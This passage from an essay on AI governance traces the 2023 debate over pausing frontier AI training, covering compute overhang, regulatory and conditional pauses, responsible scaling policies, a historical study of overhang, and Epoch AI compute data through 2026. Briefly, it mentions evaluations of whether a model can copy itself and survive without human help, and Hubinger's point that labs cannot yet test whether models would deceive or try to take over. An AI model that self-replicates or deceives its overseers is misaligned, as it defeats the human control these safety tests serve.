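Stein-Perlman accepted that a pause could end in a jump and argued about how large the jump would be. David Manheim, who had written one of the three opening essays, thought Belrose was attacking a pause that nobody wanted. On 17 September he commented under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that it contained "a giant straw man". Belrose had written about a temporary measure in some countries, whereas Manheim wanted a stopgap that would hold until stronger international regulation could take over. Manheim was annoyed partly because the other two opening essays explained this, and Belrose had had a week to read them.

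On 19 September, Manheim agreed that a fast takeoff becomes more likely if governments stop development temporarily and then remove all limits, but he wrote that "no-one is advocating that".

### A moratorium without an end date

In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), Manheim proposed a moratorium agreed between countries and international companies. New standards would sort future models into unacceptable ones that nobody may build, high-risk ones that need approval and low-risk ones that developers may release. The ban on each dangerous type of model would have no end date but need not be permanent. Safety experts would help run the system and could relax the rules for a single type once they agreed it was safe enough, so the limits would not all lapse on the same day.

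Manheim knew this would take time to negotiate. In the meantime, he wanted governments to monitor all systems larger than GPT-3. He also wanted every country to pass a law straight away that, from 2025, would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the power to refuse had reviewed it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, classed this plan as a "regulatory pause", which lasts until society has made its political preparations, so that a regulator is already in place when the pause ends.

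A regulator like this could prevent a jump by approving only models slightly more powerful than the last. But Manheim proposes review without requiring small steps. If the regulator relaxed the rules for a whole type of system at once, developers could use all the computing power that had built up for it.

Larsen, who wrote the other opening essay in favour of regulation, thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules that would reduce the risk afterwards. The licensing agency he proposed would still exist when large training runs resumed. Elmore mainly argued for public campaigning in her essay of 20 September. She wanted an indefinite pause and thought it would have to be global to be a true solution. Like Manheim's moratorium, it had no scheduled end at which a jump could occur.

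### If the stopgap does not lead to an agreement

Belrose did not see how a stopgap differed from a temporary pause, since a stopgap is temporary by definition. She told Manheim that he could not assume the measure would lead to a global pause just because he called it a stopgap, and asked whether the result would be worse than no pause if it did not. She denied that it was a straw man to expect different effects from his policies than he did.

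Manheim answered that none of the immediate steps he had proposed was a pause. Belrose thought starting the pause later would change nothing, because supporters would still fail to persuade enough countries and would then either go ahead with too few or give up.

If governments give up on a pause before it begins, developers never hold back and no overhang builds up. A pause that begins with too few countries could cause a jump, and Manheim's timetable made such a pause possible. If some countries passed his law but the international body did not exist by 2025, no model larger than GPT-4 could pass review, so those countries would have a complete ban on larger models while others had none. Each country with a ban would then have to choose between falling behind and repealing its law, and repeal could end the ban suddenly.

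Manheim replied that it matters how an agreement fails. He considered the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly effective. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which countries renounced war, was ineffective but in his view still led to a huge change. He could not think of many treaties that had backfired, although most achieve less than their supporters hoped. He accepted that there was a stronger case that a treaty can prevent a better one later.

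In the same discussion, Manheim wrote that one nuclear weapon would not destroy the world, while one malign superintelligence almost certainly would. If so, the nuclear comparison is less reassuring, because a treaty that restrained most countries but not all could fail at its main purpose. Under *What's in a Pause?*, a defender of the moratorium argued that this danger was some way off. Iran, Russia and North Korea do not produce the necessary chips and were not close to the leading developers, so monitoring chips and restricting cloud computing would probably hold them back for years.

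Gerald Monroe doubted that powerful countries would agree to a lasting ban. Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim could not name a very powerful technology, useful in the short term and either profitable or military, that anyone had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Industry could replace CFCs with something more expensive, but advanced AI has no obvious substitute. But Manheim wanted to ban only systems that nobody had shown to be safe, which is less drastic than banning a whole technology.

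### Is a temporary pause better than nothing?

Manheim claimed that nobody wanted a temporary pause, with the possible exception of Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger published a response to Manheim on 18 September. Ideally, he wanted governments to enforce a worldwide halt lasting decades, because he thought nobody had much idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. But he also thought a voluntary, temporary moratorium was obviously a good idea, though far from sufficient. If the leading companies stopped work, the world might gain several years to arrange an enforced halt.

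Manheim agreed with Belrose about temporary pauses. He expected companies to keep finding improvements for six months and then combine them in larger models, and he worried even more about hardware overhang. He also thought the overhang would depend on what companies expected. Companies confident that a pause will last six months would keep building data centres and preparing training data, but they would have reason to hold back if a regulator might never approve their next model, because the money might be wasted.

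This suggests that a halt with no end date creates less overhang per year than one that ends on a known date. Even if the halt later collapsed, it might leave less overhang than a scheduled pause of the same length. But the effect lasts only while companies expect the halt to last. Once repeal looks likely, they have a strong incentive to order chips in advance.

Bensinger thought smooth progress hardly mattered if dangerous AI was very close. If it was three years away, he did not believe anyone could learn to control it in time either way. He would therefore accept a more sudden advance in exchange for even six more months in which governments might act. He also thought a first pause might make a longer one easier to imagine.

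Manheim used hypothetical numbers to show why others might disagree. In his example, people have a 50% chance of learning to control AI if they get three years of ordinary progress, but only a 10% chance if they get a two-year pause and then 18 months of faster progress, even though the pause gives them six more months in total. He thought such a pause could be worthwhile only for somebody almost certain of doom, and he did not understand how anyone could be that certain.

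The example can be extended to answer Belrose's question about what happens if no agreement follows. Suppose a temporary pause either leads to a lasting agreement or lapses, and that people are more likely to succeed under the agreement than without any pause. Starting the pause is then worthwhile if the chance of an agreement is greater than

(success with no pause − success if the pause lapses) ÷ (success under an agreement − success if the pause lapses)

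The first row of the table uses Manheim's two figures and an assumed 90% chance of success under a lasting agreement. The second row uses invented figures to represent someone about as pessimistic as Bensinger. The third uses Belrose's estimates of the risks from alignment failure and tyranny, counting tyranny as failure and ignoring other risks.

| View | No pause | Pause lapses | Lasting agreement | Chance of agreement needed |
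|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim's example | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Deep pessimist | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| Belrose | 98–99% | Lower | 60–70% | None is high enough |

On Manheim's figures, a temporary pause is worth the risk only if an agreement is at least 50 per cent likely. That fits his wish to start building institutions before stopping anything. The pessimist can accept a one per cent chance of agreement because there is so little to lose. Belrose considers both outcomes worse than no pause, so no probability would change her mind. Overhang lowers only the estimated value of a pause that lapses, so it could decide the question for people in Manheim's position but makes little difference to the pessimist or Belrose.

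Manheim also doubted that governments could follow an expired pause with something stronger, because they would want new evidence of danger first, and the pause would have slowed the progress that produces it. If the evidence came as a jump in capabilities, governments would probably respond too late, since they usually take years to act unless they already have a plan. But his objection was to short pauses, and he thought a pause of several years with regular reviews could show whether safety was achievable or would take much longer.

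### Colbourn's indefinite stop

Greg Colbourn thought that many objections to a pause depended on the mistaken assumption that it would have a time limit. On 22 September he told Belrose that any serious pause would be indefinite and would end only when there was global consensus on how to keep AI from causing a catastrophe. He asked when any international treaty or moratorium had ever had a fixed expiry date. Several have had one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their offensive missiles for five years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

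Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, written in October, went further and attributed worries about overhang to "unreasonable assumptions". He put p(doom), the probability of doom, at about 90% if AGI was developed. He argued that nobody would suddenly lift strict global limits on computing power, and that governments would raise them slowly once there was consensus on safety, testing models along the way.

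Colbourn wanted regulators to enforce the limits by requiring the few large chip makers and data centre companies to build detection and remote shutdown into their products. As in Yudkowsky's plan, governments would regularly lower the compute limit. Later, they would also restrict hardware development, when forbidden training runs were at risk of becoming too cheap to police.

That could happen quickly by Colbourn's own figures. He estimated that better algorithms multiplied effective training compute by 2.5 every year. To offset this, a limit that started at GPT-4's level would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years, to less compute than GPT-3 used. A training run at the new limit would cost about $100,000, based on GPT-4's estimated cost and Belrose's rate of chip improvement. If the limit then lapsed, developers with constant budgets could train on about 400 times as much compute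 as the law had allowed. Stopping chip improvements from the beginning would reduce this to about 100 times.

Colbourn did not think enforcement on this scale would require a global police state. He expected much of the restraint to come from a taboo, as it does with human cloning, and compared large clusters of GPUs to enriched uranium, which inspectors monitor without a world government. But governments and companies have much more to gain from advanced AI than from cloning a person. The uranium comparison also gets weaker as the limit falls, because a $100,000 run doesn't need a conspicuous cluster. Enforcement would then depend more on the taboo, even as breaking it became cheaper.

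Colbourn's plan also allowed training to resume without a consensus on safety if there was a global democratic mandate, even if experts still put the risk at 1% or 10%. People might vote for this because they needed AGI to solve some other problem, or because most of them wanted to take the gamble. He described the slow restart for the case in which experts agree on a way forward, and voters willing to accept a 10% risk might not be patient enough for it.

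Colbourn accepted that a pause could begin in one country, cover only some kinds of AI or have an end date, provided the aim was to make it global and indefinite. Belrose's question about a stopgap that never becomes a global agreement therefore also applies to Colbourn's plan.

### A jump or a permanent ban?

If Belrose and Barnett are both right, supporters of a pause face a dilemma. Developers would catch up suddenly when a temporary pause ended. An indefinite pause would avoid this, but governments would have to enforce it for as long as it lasted, might never lift it, and would have to give somebody enough power to stop everyone else.

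A six-month pause largely avoids the dilemma because little overhang builds up. For longer pauses, lifting the limit in stages is a real alternative, but it prolongs enforcement, to ten years for a five-year stop followed by a five-year rise. Enforcement probably gets easier in the second five years, because breaking the rules then means paying for a training run above a rising limit. Manheim's reviews are another alternative, since a regulator that judges each model separately never has to choose between banning all of them and allowing all of them. The regulator would still need the power to refuse models, but a treaty with inspections concentrates much less power than a world government.

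An indefinite pause could also fail gradually. Suppose developers could afford runs 400 times larger than the limit, and governments gave in to lobbying by raising the limit fourfold every year. The limit would take more than four years to reach what developers could afford, even if that amount stopped growing. This would be a badly run version of lifting the limit in stages, but not a single jump. Barnett's example of a government that drops its ban to win a war is much worse, because the limit disappears at once.

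In that case, the world could suffer both harms in the dilemma. Governments would have spent years building the powers needed to enforce the ban, and the overhang would be larger than after a short pause. Colbourn's falling limit would make this jump even larger, unless companies had believed in the ban enough to stop buying chips.

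## How the exchange was judged, October to December 2023

In October 2023 Scott Alexander summarised debate week in *Pause For Thought*, sorting the participants' views into five kinds. The simplest was the letter's proposal, a halt of six months or some other fixed period. He gave two reasons why this would leave the world worse off, the first being compute overhang.

| Kind | When it would start and end | Participants he linked to it |
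|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Starts now, ends on a fixed date | None |
| Surgical pause | Starts just before AI becomes dangerous, ends before rivals catch up | Stein-Perlman, an anonymous laboratory researcher |
| Regulatory pause | Starts now, ends when a regulator is ready | Manheim, Larsen |
| Total stop | Starts now, might last a few decades | Bensinger, Elmore |
| No pause | – | Belrose |

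According to Alexander, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter. He thought the letter was a compromise between other positions, and that people had signed it to support one of those. Bensinger came closest to defending the simple pause, but only as a step towards a much longer halt. Elmore complained in an email to Alexander that he had relied too much on opponents for his distinction between a simple pause and a regulatory one. She wrote that campaigners like her mostly wanted a long pause that would leave time for alignment research or effective regulation.

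Alexander described overhang much as Belrose did and expected "one giant jump" when the pause ended. A six-month pause would open a gap of at most a factor of two, so "giant" is too strong. Alexander also reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. If they were right, the pause would not slow any company or cause a jump.

Alexander did not raise overhang against the surgical pause, though it could last longer. He suggested that if China were two years behind, the West should pause for just under two years. On the earlier estimates, a pause of that length would open a gap of between 1.7 and 16 times, just as AI was about to become dangerous. In another email that Alexander published, Stein-Perlman warned that a compute limit meant to last until powerful AI arrived could end early if the United States saw China catching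 up, and that laboratories would then use the spare compute.

Alexander was willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause, and a strong one if other countries joined. He thought a lot depended on whether better models would make alignment research easier. The few alignment researchers he had asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. If that was typical, a short pause would do their research little harm, even if companies caught up completely afterwards.

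### A pause that waits for a dangerous capability

The anonymous researcher, who worked at a major AI laboratory, had argued for a conditional pause in one of the last essays of debate week. Regulators would require a developer to stop improving its AI once standard tests showed that a system had reached a certain level of risk, with some margin for error. The developer could continue after giving sufficient evidence that the risk would not arise. One possible test is whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. The threshold might be completing 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

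The researcher took seriously two main objections to this plan: overhang, and the prospect of less cautious developers catching up. Both outcomes seemed less bad to the researcher than continuing when a model looked as if it might be very dangerous.

If governments wait for a dangerous capability before imposing a pause, no overhang builds up beforehand, because developers keep using the compute they can afford. But once the pause begins, an overhang builds up close to the dangerous level. Suppose the largest training run quadruples every year, starting from 1 unit in year 0, and AI becomes dangerous at 4,096 units. Governments could impose a two-year pause immediately, or wait until a 1,024-unit model fails its tests in year 5. The table assumes that developers catch up fully in either case.

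| Pause | First dangerous model | Size of that model | Time with the 1,024-unit model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 6 | 4,096 units | 1 year |
| Years 0 to 2 | Year 6 | 4,096 units | 1 year |
| Years 5 to 7 | Year 7 | 16,384 units | 2 years |

The immediate pause changes nothing near the dangerous level, and researchers lose a year with a 4-unit model. The conditional pause delays dangerous AI by a year and gives people twice as long to study a model just below the dangerous level, but the next model is then 16 times larger than any they have studied, instead of four times. Regulators could avoid this by allowing only fourfold steps after the pause, but the proposal as the researcher described it has no such rule. Evidence that a slightly larger model is safe might not apply to one 16 times larger.

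In reply to Belrose, the researcher gave three reasons why overhang and racing would matter much less for a conditional pause. Progress would be slower by then, the pause would be a temporary measure to improve safeguards, and broader support would make it easier to enforce on everyone. Slower progress would help a lot if it meant companies had stopped raising their budgets, since rising budgets account for most of the gap. But AI might become dangerous while spending was still rising quickly, as Gloor had warned in the spring. Broad support would make a government less likely to drop the pause suddenly, but it would not limit what developers did after the pause ended as planned.

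The researcher also expected a conditional pause to last longer than one imposed in 2023, because clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. A longer pause would leave more time for safety work but also let a larger gap build up.

Manheim preferred to ban very large models until a regulator existed. He did not think anyone could write a clear criterion for too much risk, partly because nobody knew how capabilities arise. The researcher answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was itself such a criterion, and that many more people would support a rule tied to visible danger. The researcher added that such a rule would be easier to introduce because no company would have to stop anything it was already doing.

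### Responsible scaling policies

Some companies were starting to write conditional pauses into their own rules. In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or scaling up its systems until those protections improved. In mid-October 2023, Anthropic was the only developer with such a policy.

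Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that the pause campaign lacked a coherent policy. He wrote that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition included in RSPs. He hoped governments would later turn the companies' policies into law.

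Hubinger did not discuss overhang, but his plan affects it. Laboratories would keep training larger models until one failed a test, so people could study every model up to that point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that such a plan slows a company only where "absolutely necessary", and one of Hubinger's critics quoted the remark against him. But a failed test could lead to a long pause. Hubinger thought developers could reliably test what a model is able to do, but nobody yet knew how to reliably test what it would try to do. Laboratories whose models might be able to take over would therefore have to stop until they understood the models' inner workings well enough to rule out deception. This could take years, and the overhang would grow throughout unless the laboratories moved much of their money from scaling to interpretability, as Hubinger expected.

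The AI researcher David Krueger doubted that the tests were as reliable as Hubinger claimed, because people often find new ways to get more out of an existing model. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated the claim. If the tests miss a capability, the pause starts too late, regardless of how large the overhang is.

Hubinger also wrote that nobody liked the six-month pause or was advocating it. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied under the user name aaguirre that the letter's pause "should still happen". He wanted it to stay in place until developers had shown outside organisations that it was safe to continue. In his view the letter was a response to an uncontrolled race to train larger models without reasonable assurances of safety, and had never depended on a particular capability. He expected a company that paused on its own to face pressure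 to resume from the same competition that was driving it to scale.

On this reading, the letter's pause resembles the indefinite ones that Manheim and Elmore wanted, and it could last long enough for a large overhang to build up. Aguirre thought developers might already have reached a point where nobody knew how to make the next generation safe, and that doing so might not be possible. He did not say how quickly developers should be allowed to catch up if somebody found a way.

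### Christiano and Karnofsky on partial pauses

Two other supporters of RSPs discussed the overhang problem directly. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that a long, global and well-enforced pause could reduce risk significantly if it also stopped production of some kinds of computing hardware. He was much less sure about a pause that applied only to large training runs in the West and did not restrict hardware. Its main drawbacks would be that AI development would catch up faster later, with more hardware available, and would shift to laxer countries.

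Christiano suggested that governments might instead limit how fast the effective training compute of the most advanced models grows, to give society "a smoother ramp". Unlike Stein-Perlman's doubling limit on training compute, this limit would also count gains from better algorithms.

RSPs might break up a jump in a similar way. A commenter on Christiano's post mentioned tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and thought critics might reasonably argue that these steps were too large. A developer closing a sixteenfold gap would reach two tests. The tests could stop it from training a model it was not prepared for, but it might pass both in a single training run, leaving the public no time to learn from an intermediate model.

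Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, went further than Christiano in describing the pause he would like. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately stop enlarging general AI models, building the most useful training chips and working on algorithms that would significantly help. Developers would resume only as far as they could with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again. He thought it plausible that these small advances and pauses should continue for decades. Little overhang could build up, because everything that contributes to it would stop too.

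One commenter argued that a hardware pause lasting more than ten years would probably destroy companies like Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and doubted that the public would support such a pause. Another thought the damage would depend on the details of the pause, since chip makers could sell new products for monitoring how customers used their chips.

Karnofsky worried that campaigning for his ideal would produce a "partial pause" that stopped only large training runs. It might end because developers found a way around the law, because governments accepted weak safeguards, or because people decided that the campaigners had cried wolf. Progress might then be extraordinarily fast and the international race more intense. Even so, he did not oppose every partial pause:

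| | Pause he thought probably good | Pause he thought bad |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of the US Congress with broad public support | Executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn |
| Intended end | When science offers a convincing way to limit the risks | Not stated |
| Enforcement | Perhaps weak at first | Spotty |
| Limits on hardware and algorithms | None | None |

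Neither pause limits hardware, so the same amount of overhang could build up each year under both. They differ mainly in how likely they are to last and to lead to something better. Karnofsky had very low confidence in these judgements, but they suggest that he considered the way a pause ended more important than whether chips kept improving during it. Belrose had also emphasised how a pause would end, but she expected any pause that Western governments adopted to end badly.

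### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts published *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a study that looked for historical evidence on the question. It covers several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies of record performance and a database with 135 entries, most of which track cost and production. Heninger looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted this as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the rapid growth came from an input that had kept improving. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

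The closest match he found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime, but jet engines were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very rapidly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before another pause.

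Other cases looked similar on a graph but had different causes. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up completely, because one new generation of cable needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators improved slowly whenever an old design was reaching its limits and quickly after physicists invented a new one. No outside restriction caused either pause, so these cases are weak evidence about the effects of a ban.

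Prohibition banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 until its repeal in 1933. Industry improved during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers might have been able to cut their costs suddenly when the ban ended. Heninger could not find comparable cost data. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost. This is weak evidence because consumption also depends on income and taxes, and Prohibition ended during the Great Depression.

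Heninger also used nuclear power as an example of a field where people do not expect overhang. Reactors got steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s, then much more expensive as safety rules tightened. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could cut costs tenfold, back to their level before the increase. Overhang would mean that costs returned to the 1960s trend, making reactors about a million times cheaper, which nobody predicts.

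A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* thought nuclear power was a good example of overhang. Engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The commenter expected that if governments relaxed the rules, growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then speed up. That would be an overhang in the sense of unused potential, but without the sudden jump that Belrose feared.

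Another commenter suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a case. The great powers agreed in 1922 to limit their warships, and the treaty system broke down in 1936. Aircraft kept improving during this time, and the US Navy's tonnage grew nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger found an apparent overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval historian then convinced him that the figures were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. The US fleet also grew mainly because the country was at war, so the case is a poor test of what a treaty does by itself. It does resemble Barnett's example of a war that ends a ban and creates sudden demand for the banned technology.

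Heninger answered the question in his title with "No", which several readers thought too strong given the land speed record. He concluded more carefully that overhang is plausible and would be bad, but that people should not treat it as the most likely result of a temporary pause. He thought AI progress would more probably resume at a similar or slower rate, if the ban ended at all.

The study's main weakness is that it contains few real tests. Of its several hundred graphs, only those showing a pause imposed from outside are relevant, and Heninger did not say how many there were. If there had been five, and one led to rapid catch-up, the true rate of rapid catch-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. AI may also be unusual. One reader suggested that most technologies are limited by the pace of research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would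 keep getting cheaper during a pause.

Heninger offered three possible explanations for the lack of examples, and they would not all help supporters of a pause:

- **Bans rarely end completely.** He cited research on laws that voters had narrowly approved in state referendums, about 40% of which were still in force a century later. This makes a sudden jump less likely, but it also supports Barnett's fear that a temporary pause could become permanent.
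- **A ban drives away investors and talented staff.** They might not return quickly. This is plausible for a ban of several years, but they would have little reason to leave during a six-month pause.
- **A ban reduces demand for the input.** AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so chips would probably improve more slowly without them. Racing cars, by contrast, account for almost none of the market for jet engines. This is the best of the three explanations for doubting Belrose's figures, and it agrees with Stein-Perlman's point that new models help pay for later growth.

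### Which arguments persuaded people

Forum votes roughly show which replies to Belrose readers liked. In one stored copy of the discussion under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Manheim's complaint about a straw man has 71 points and Stein-Perlman's comment on overhang has 17. Manheim commented a day after Stein-Perlman, so timing doesn't explain the difference. Two other popular comments, with 71 and 62 points, are about alignment. Stein-Perlman's argument for a high compute limit has 30.

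Readers vote for many reasons, including clarity, tone and loyalty to a side, and the forum records agreement with a comment separately from its points. Stein-Perlman's most popular comment, with 44 points, criticised Belrose for sounding one-sided, and he added a note regretting that readers had voted it above his comments on her arguments. Short complaints are also easier to judge than technical analysis. Belrose's essay has 141 points, so many readers evidently valued it while also supporting its critics.

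Stated changes of mind are better evidence, but there were only a few. Chris Leong wrote that Belrose's essay had made him "more pessimistic on a pause". One of his reasons was that it was unclear how much extra time a pause would gain and how much crunch time it would lose, which is the central concern of the overhang objection. He still rejected Belrose's view that alignment was clearly going well.

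After the debate, Manheim listed the points on which he had changed his mind, and Alexander quoted the list in *Pause For Thought*. Gerald Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued. Barnett had persuaded him that a simple pause for a fixed period was more likely than he had thought, and he agreed with Barnett about how bad it might be. This weakens his straw man complaint, because he now thought governments might adopt a temporary pause even if nobody was advocating one.

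The anonymous researcher weakly agreed with Belrose that overhang counted against an unconditional pause. The researcher also became somewhat more optimistic about the pause campaign, partly because Elmore had acknowledged objections like overhang.

By the end of the year, several writers were treating overhang as a problem with particular kinds of pause. Alexander applied it to a short pause with a fixed end, and Christiano and Karnofsky to pauses that left hardware unrestricted. None of them estimated how large the jump in capabilities after a pause would be, so Stein-Perlman's arguments about its size seem to have spread less than the idea of pausing later, once some condition was met. It is hard to say how much the debate influenced these writers, because OpenAI and Grace had discussed similar ideas before the letter, and Christiano and Karnofsky did not credit anyone with changing their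 minds about overhang.

Heninger's study gave opponents of the objection new evidence to cite. A later commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* wrote that the hardware overhang argument had "poor grounding", and that alignment researchers were weakening efforts to restrict AI companies by repeating it. The commenter cited AI Impacts and said it had found no historical parallels, but did not mention the land speed record or Heninger's view that an overhang was still plausible.

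## What happened to training compute after the letter

No government imposed the pause the letter asked for, and none of the leading laboratories adopted it. Max Tegmark, the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that companies had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop their work towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He still considered it a success because it had brought his concerns into the mainstream, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*.

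On 13 April 2023, Altman corrected an early version of the letter, which had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. He said that it was not and would not for some time, and called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect, Gizmodo reported. He added that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

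OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost 28 months after Altman spoke. It had already released a model larger than GPT-4, called GPT-4.5, that February. Altman's remark about work on top of GPT-4 turned out to be more important, since much of the later progress came from training existing models further.

### The largest training runs since GPT-4

The table shows estimates by Epoch AI, except for GPT-5, whose figure comes from a separate table that Epoch AI keeps of models' capabilities.

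| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 times |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 times |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 17 times |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10 times |
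| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 24 times |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 3 times |

Developers often disclose too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, so Epoch AI infers it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It labels its estimates for both GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as low-precision, so the 2.4-fold difference between them does not settle which model took more compute.

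Grok 3 is the first model that clearly used more training compute than GPT-4, and it came out 23 months later. Epoch AI has published two estimates of Grok 3's compute, 17 and 22 times GPT-4's. The two estimates for GPT-4.5 are further apart, at 3 and 10 times GPT-4's.

Judging by Grok 4's figure, training compute for the largest run grew 3.9-fold a year after GPT-4. Epoch AI's fitted trend for all notable models since 2010 is 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Growth after the letter was therefore roughly normal, or slightly slow.

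Growth in training compute after July 2025 is much harder to estimate. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If nobody had done a larger run by then, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged only 2.5-fold a year. But leading 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 have no compute estimates, and some of them probably used more compute than Grok 4 because developers had far more hardware by 2026.

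### Would a six-month limit have constrained anyone?

In Epoch AI's data, no model released during the six months of the proposed pause used more training compute than GPT-4. Google's PaLM 2 used the most, at about a third of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 also led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, for roughly a year. No model since has led for much more than three months.

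However, release dates are a poor guide to when models were trained. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) warns of the lag between training and release, and OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for more than six months after training it. If Google spent even three months preparing Gemini 1.0 Ultra for release, it was probably training the model during the proposed pause. A limit at GPT-4's level might then have stopped that training, assuming Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more compute than GPT-4.

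Google is the only developer in the data that a six-month pause would likely have constrained, so the people who said in 2023 that it would barely constrain anyone were about right. This weakens the case for the pause as a way to gain time, but it also weakens the overhang objection, since few developers would have had anything to catch up on.

On the central estimates, a two-year limit would have blocked several models that were up to 2.4 times over it, and then Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. Larsen's fourfold annual growth implies a 16-fold gap after two years, and Grok 3, released after 23 months, used 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The simple calculations from 2023 therefore gave a good estimate of how large a training run developers could do after two years without a limit. With a limit, the largest possible run could have been smaller if developers had bought fewer chips in the meantime.

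### How quickly developers could scale up

Stein-Perlman had suggested in 2023 that engineering problems might keep companies from carrying out a much larger run for years, however much they spent. xAI's models are evidence against this, at least for increases of about tenfold:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 2.9 × 10^24 | – |
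| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 10 times |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 12 times |

xAI multiplied its training compute by about 120 in 15 months. Grok-2 only brought the company to the level of its rivals, which had already shown that runs of that size worked. But with Grok 3 it went about seven times beyond the largest earlier run on record, and it did so six months after releasing Grok-2. The sixteenfold increase that Belrose feared at the end of a ten-year pause therefore looks feasible within a year or so, provided that a company has the chips.

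Barnett's millionfold increase still looks out of reach in the short term. It would take ten years at fourfold growth a year, and the hardware supply has been growing more slowly than that. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, and the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

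One developer's computing capacity can grow faster than the total supply if it takes a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Even then, according to Epoch AI, the five best-equipped laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. A laboratory with enough money could have rented much more.

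Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

### Unused capacity without a ban

OpenAI had 17 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, but it trained GPT-5 with only about three times as much compute as it used for GPT-4. About half of its capacity in 2025 went to serving users. Much of the rest probably went to experiments, which had taken up most of its research compute in 2024.

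Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month. At that rate, a developer with sole use of the site for three months could have trained a model with over 60 times GPT-4's compute, about 2.5 times as much as Grok 4 used and 19 times as much as GPT-5. This is a rough upper limit, because one enormous run is harder to organise than many separate ones and the owner would have to stop all other work at the site.

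Gwern had pointed out in March 2023 that training runs were already smaller than they could have been. By the end of 2025, there was a gap, not caused by any law, between the compute used to train GPT-5 and what a large data centre could supply. It was slightly bigger than the gap Belrose had expected from ten years of better chips.

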